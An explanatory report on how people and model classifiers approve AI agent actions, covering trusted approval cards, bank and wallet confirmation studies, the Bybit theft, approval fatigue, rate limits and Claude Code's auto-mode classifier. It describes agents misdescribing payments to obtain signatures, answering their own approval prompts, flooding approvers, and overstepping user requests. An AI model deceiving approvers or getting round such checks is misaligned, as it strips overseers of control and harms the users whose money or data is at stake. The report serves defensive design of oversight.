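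In Tamarin's counterexample, the agent requests a payment of 500 to an attacker but describes it as a payment of 5 to Alice. The user reads the description and approves, and the phone signs the digest of the payment of 500. The protocol has run correctly, and the signature is genuine.

In a dispute about the blind copy, the firm could show an auditor a valid signature from the owner's phone for an email with two recipients. The auditor might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the owner had agreed to send it to both.

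With ASU's trusted card, the proof that the person agreed to the operation depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the trusted fields, only the real owner can register the first passkey, and the page shows the operation it asks the phone to sign. Software can't force anyone to read the right part of the card, but it can leave out the agent's sentence. To stop an agent from registering its own key in the owner's name, ASU requires a single-use code, which the owner gets through a channel the agent can't reach.

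A misleading page is hard to detect afterwards. The signature still passes an outsider's check, so the record looks the same as it would if the page had been accurate.

ASU puts the card on a phone so that the agent's own computer can't interfere with it. In the experiments, the phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's computer. The results were the same in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because ASU offered standing grants. But the experiments didn't include tampering with the computer's screen, which is the threat the phone is meant to protect against, so they couldn't have shown a benefit.

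An agent that can take screenshots and control the mouse could see and answer its own approval prompts. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while an approval is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation software on the same machine. OpenClaw advises against combining approval prompts with unrestricted control of the computer if the owner doesn't trust the model.

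### What bank customers and wallet users notice

Banks have shown customers transaction details on a second device for years, so there is some evidence from real people. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examined online banking in which customers confirm transfers through a separate channel. The bank texts the customer the transfer details and a code. The customer is supposed to check the details and then type the code into the bank's website. If malware on the computer has changed the destination account, the text message shows the changed number.

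*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), a later paper by three members of the team, gives the main figures. Because customers failed to notice the wrong digits, 21% of attacks succeeded when half the digits of the account number were wrong, and 61% succeeded when only one in eight was wrong.

The message in this experiment showed the wrong number in full, on a device that the attacker didn't control. But people are bad at comparing long numbers, so a display that relies on them to do so gives less protection than it seems to. Email addresses that differ by one letter present the same problem.

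Alzomai and colleagues proposed letting software do the comparing. The customer photographs the transfer on the computer screen, and the phone reads the photo and checks it against the bank's message. In a trial with 12 people and the phones of the time, this worked in 49 of 60 attempts. An approval system for a recurring job can compare without a camera because it already has a record of the last approved operation. It can label an address "new recipient" instead of relying on the owner to spot the difference.

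A newer experiment shows that people may also compare the details with the wrong source. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices using the confirmation method they used with their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and showed the false number on the web page that asked for the confirmation code. Many participants compared the number on their device with the matching one on that web page instead of the one on the invoice. A majority didn't check at all. People with a technical background were less likely to be deceived.

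The owner of the Friday job could make the same mistake by comparing the approval card with the agent's chat message. If the agent has the wrong address, both will show it. A useful comparison needs a source the agent didn't write, such as the accountant's last invoice or the firm's contact list.

Cryptocurrency wallets are a closer comparison to AI agents than bank transfers are, because the requests vary much more. A wallet is a program that holds a user's keys and asks the user to sign requests from websites. One request may log the user in, and the next may give a website permission to spend the user's money. The wallet often shows these requests as raw code.

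Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 wallet users for *What I Sign Is Not What I See*. Of these, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few looked at details such as the expiry time. The researchers also showed 30 people simulated requests. Twelve said they would sign one that gave unlimited permission to spend, and 13 would sign an ordinary spending request, even though participants rated the unlimited one as much riskier. But across all eight requests in the study, people were less inclined to sign when they saw more risk.

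The team then built software that decodes a request and explains it in a sentence, such as one saying that the user is allowing a service to spend up to 100 USDC, a digital dollar. In an experiment with 128 experienced wallet users, half saw an ordinary wallet screen and half saw the same screen with the explanation. Those who saw the explanation identified risky requests better, felt more confident and found the task less demanding.

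This experiment is encouraging for approval cards because it involved real people and the decoder took its explanation from the request itself. So a short summary can help, provided trusted software writes it. But the decoded version also had coloured risk labels, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. Participants also had no money at risk, and a decoder that wrongly put a green label on a dangerous request could do a lot of damage.

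### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft to about 21 February and attributes it to North Korea, but doesn't describe how the approval failed. Accounts of that failure come from Bybit and outside analysts.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from several people. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the team was making a routine transfer between two company wallets, according to a summary by the security firm CertiK. Zhou was the last to sign. All the signers saw the correct address and transaction in Safe{Wallet}, the wallet software they were using, but what they signed was different and gave the attackers control of the wallet.

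Bybit later reported that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to get into the wallet provider's systems. The investigators it hired found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

ASU's proofs assume an honest page, so they don't cover this failure. The signatures were genuine, and the system carried out what the signers had signed. Having several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same faulty display. Similarly, if a firm requires two managers to approve a payment and both read the same page, the second may catch the first's mistake, but neither can tell when the page is wrong.

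The signers also had hardware wallets, small separate devices that hold the keys. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM said the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on these devices. Checking might have stopped the theft, but only if the signers could have understood what the device showed. An approver who can't read the code on the screen still sees only part of the action, even if the device displays it accurately.

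The missing safeguard was a second, readable view of the transaction that didn't depend on the wallet provider's website. An approval system for agents could offer this by having a second program, on another machine, build its own card from the same descriptor. It would also compute the digest itself and check that it matches the one the phone is about to sign. This would be excessive for the Friday email, where a card that lists every recipient is probably enough. It would make more sense for a job that can change the bank account the firm sends money to.

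## Do approvers keep checking when requests repeat?

By the fiftieth Friday, the owner has answered 49 weeks of approval cards for the report, and every request was fine. Even if the fiftieth card is complete and accurate, and its second line shows a blind copy to an unknown address, it protects the firm only if the owner still reads that line.

Habituation and approval fatigue both make approvers less likely to keep checking. Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they see it. Approval fatigue means that people take less care after making too many decisions. Two cards a week won't tire the owner of the Friday job, but the owner can still get used to them. An hourly job that produces 72 cards a day can cause both problems.

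Recurring requests are hard to keep checking carefully because nearly every one is legitimate and looks like the last. An unexpected approval card in a chat can itself be a warning, but the owner of a job that runs every Friday expects its card. Approving without reading has also caused no problems so far, so the owner learns to see reading as wasted effort.

### Experiments with people

The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from 2010 to 2013 which found that few people read or understood the permission screens when installing an app, and that people tended to accept consent boxes that looked familiar. The research also found that how well a security warning worked depended heavily on its design.

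The largest recent experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

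Habituation or fatigue could explain that decline, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. But testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before its prompts could have worn them down. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts without checking, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also used the result to promote a feature that replaces manual approval.

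*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action.

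Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would break a restriction the user had set. People who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Two other groups saw the exact action, the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps, and did better, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests that people approved |
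|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, with full evidence | 6 of 12 | 24% or 33%, depending on the layout |
| Yan, with approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 86% |

People did worse in the experiments where bad requests were rarer. The experiments differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence, but a recurring job is most like the bottom row of the table. None of the experiments followed one person through fifty weekly requests, so they don't show how quickly an owner stops reading the Friday approval card.

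Careful reading also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the full evidence. At 33 seconds a card, reviewing the Friday job would take about a minute a week, while reviewing the hourly job would take 40 minutes a day.

### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

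The approval rate depends on the requests as well as the approver:

`approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × m`

Here *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *f* is the share of good requests that the approver refuses, and *m* is the share of bad requests that the approver accepts. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests from the hourly job is bad. An owner who judges every request correctly approves 99.9%, and an owner who reads nothing approves 100%, so their records differ only by one refusal about every two weeks.

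Other figures are better evidence of whether people are reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though they may do so because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Users who approve less often may be supervising in a different way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to the text of that study, reposted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), this share rises with experience, but so does the rate at which users interrupt the agent, from 5%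 of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, which the owner of a job that runs at six in the morning can't do.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. So if the owner approves 40 Friday emails, the software shouldn't turn those approvals into a standing grant by itself. It could suggest a grant limited to the same recipient, as Yan proposes, and let the owner decide.

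*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing approvals with rollbacks, changes that someone later had to undo. If people approve more requests without edits while rollbacks also rise, that is a reason not to give the agent more freedom. For the Friday job, a correction sent to the accountant would count as a rollback.

A firm can also test the approver directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's work and checking whether the person catches them. For example, the firm could send the owner an approval card for an email with the wrong recipient, which the software would never send even if the owner approved it. A single miss would be informative, but a few catches would prove little. If the firm ran four such tests a year, an owner who notices only half of these errors would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

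### Asking about fewer operations

Too many prompts can lead people to switch them all off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One example was `python3 setup.py`, which looks as routine as the Friday command but can run anything in the script.

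Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how fatigue could make a system that asks more often less safe. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*, and then becomes less reliable with each request:

`r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))`

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests so far, and *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous one. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous request at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onward. The hourly job with 72 cards would pass the 65th request every day.

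Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking only about the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not measure real people.

Kodathala and colleagues also simulated fatigue, with different tasks. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the software asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the attacks that succeeded under selective asking came from actions that no longer needed a card. The ranking of the three policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the small advantage of selective asking is only weak evidence in its favor. Removing cards helps only if the remaining ones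 cover the operations most likely to do harm.

For work that doesn't change, exact standing grants are the safest way to remove approval cards. They also make any new card unusual enough to notice, but they depend on the owner having read the first card carefully.

Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful decisions. A second group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But when prompted about an action that went beyond the user's request, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group prompted about every action.

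The comparison doesn't show that writing rules made people careless, because the second group saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Yan also recruited more people for that group later, though the result was similar without them. These differences don't as easily explain why some people approved actions they had earlier ruled out. For 56 of these prompts, the person had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take that action, but in 24 cases they approved it. Participants in all the groups reported a strong sense of control.

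For the Friday job, a rule that the agent may never email anyone except the accountant is therefore safer than a rule that it must ask before emailing someone new. The owner decides once, while thinking about the question, and nobody has to decide again at a busy moment. However, someone must edit the rule when the firm changes accountants.

### Showing differences and batching requests

When an operation needs a card, the software can show what has changed since the last approval. A Friday card could start with "New recipient: archive@mail.example" and put the unchanged fields behind a button. But if the owner sees "Only the week number has changed" for 49 weeks, they may get used to that sentence too. A better design would let the week number vary within a bounded grant and keep the card for other changes.

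If the owner missed the blind copy on the first card, it becomes part of the approved version, and later lists of differences won't show it. The software should therefore show the whole operation again from time to time, for example when the grant expires.

The important change may also lie outside the card's fields. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file. The recipient and file name look normal, so the card has to show where the contents came from.

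The design uses one sentence to connect the earlier steps with the pending email. People approved 24% of unsafe requests with this layout and 33% when the same facts appeared in a chronological log. They also decided about five seconds faster with this layout. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the layout may not have helped. With either layout, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several connected steps.

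Batching puts several requests on one card. The hourly job could collect its 24 summaries and request approval once a day, which would give the approver more time to read each request. But a careless click would then approve 24 operations instead of one, and most of the summaries would be out of date by the time they went out. Batching suits work that can wait, such as a week's supplier payments, especially if the software lists new payees and unusual amounts first.

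People may not like a single check at the end, either. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way. This result shows what people prefer, but not how many mistakes they catch.

### Limits on the number of requests

A compromised agent could wear down the approver by sending many requests. Limiting how often the agent may ask is a safeguard against this, but Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could test for one. In five of them, a single model response could create 20 pending requests.

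ASU has these limits:

- one pending card per session, with identical retries merged
- six calls a minute per session
- three pending approvals per user across all sessions
- a lockout after three denials.

The team tested the limits with its attentive but imperfect simulated approver. Without limits, a harmful request eventually got through in every trial. With limits, that happened in 45% to 60% of trials. Each request the limits still allow is another chance for the approver to make a mistake. For example, an approver who misses 20% of bad requests has a 49% chance of approving at least one of three such requests (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

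Limits work better if the software also asks for approval of fewer routine actions. In Turan's model, a malicious action follows a stream of harmless ones. When the software asked about 88% of the harmless actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it asked about 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until there had been about 100 harmless actions.

If each run of a recurring job starts a new session, the limits per session reset, so the software should also count requests and denials across the whole job. The cap of three pending approvals could block legitimate work overnight, because an hourly job that sends one request per run would reach it by the third hour if the owner was asleep and the requests stayed open. Replacing the old summary request with the newest one would avoid this.

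### Letting a model review first

A model can review every request without fatigue and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. In OpenClaw's "auto" mode, commands on the allowlist run immediately, and an automatic reviewer examines other eligible commands. The reviewer can allow a command once, deny it and give the agent a reason, or refer it to a person. It may approve only low-risk and medium-risk commands, and some types of command always go to a person because OpenClaw can't determine everything they will run.

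This could suit the Friday command. If it isn't on the allowlist, the reviewer could allow `--week 50` once and look at `--week 51` a week later, without creating a broad standing grant. The usual check for changes to the script would still apply. There seem to be no published error rates for OpenClaw's reviewer.

Claude Code's equivalent is also called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and it became generally available in July. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan.

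As Anthropic first described the system, tools that only read data and edits to files inside the project could run without review. Most other actions went to a classifier model, which made a quick yes-or-no decision and reasoned more carefully only if that check raised a concern. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If the program has no screen for prompts, it stops instead, so a job started by a plain scheduler would end unfinished at that point.

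The published error rates vary widely with the test.

| What the classifier judged | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
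| 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 32% of those it reviewed |

The first four rows are Anthropic's results. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions. The last row comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an early version in April, using tasks in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not. About 37% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier did not check. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the harmful ones.

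Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. Their result still matters for recurring jobs, since an instruction such as "clean up old reports" leaves the same kind of doubt about what the agent may delete. An instruction that states the folder and the age of the files would give any reviewer a clearer limit to check.

#### Can a model catch another model's mistakes?

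A model reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic's classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the agent and its reviewer could both be Claude models. If both interpret "clean up old reports" as including the archive, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake.

Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and a malicious comment in the sales database doesn't reach the classifier as a tool result. A separate check looks for such text before the agent reads it. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far.

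This addresses the worry about persuasion well, but it doesn't rule out a shared misunderstanding. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Hiding the tool results also prevents the reviewer from checking some details, such as whether an address the agent picked from a contact list is really on that list.

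A model from another company might make different mistakes, though the earlier experiment with 15 models suggests that what the reviewer sees also matters a great deal. Fixed rules are more clearly independent. A list of permitted recipients will stop an email to anyone not on it, even if the agent and the reviewer would both approve it.

A person who reviews commands after the model may catch few of the dangerous ones it missed, at least when working through a long series of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those 116, about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

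Users can also approve actions that a model has correctly flagged. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and sent ten to the user for approval, including all seven that went beyond the request. The users then approved 46% of those seven. The prompts described each action without recommending an answer. Users might reject more of these actions if the prompt gave the model's reason for stopping, such as "this recipient is not in the job's instructions", but Yan didn't test this.
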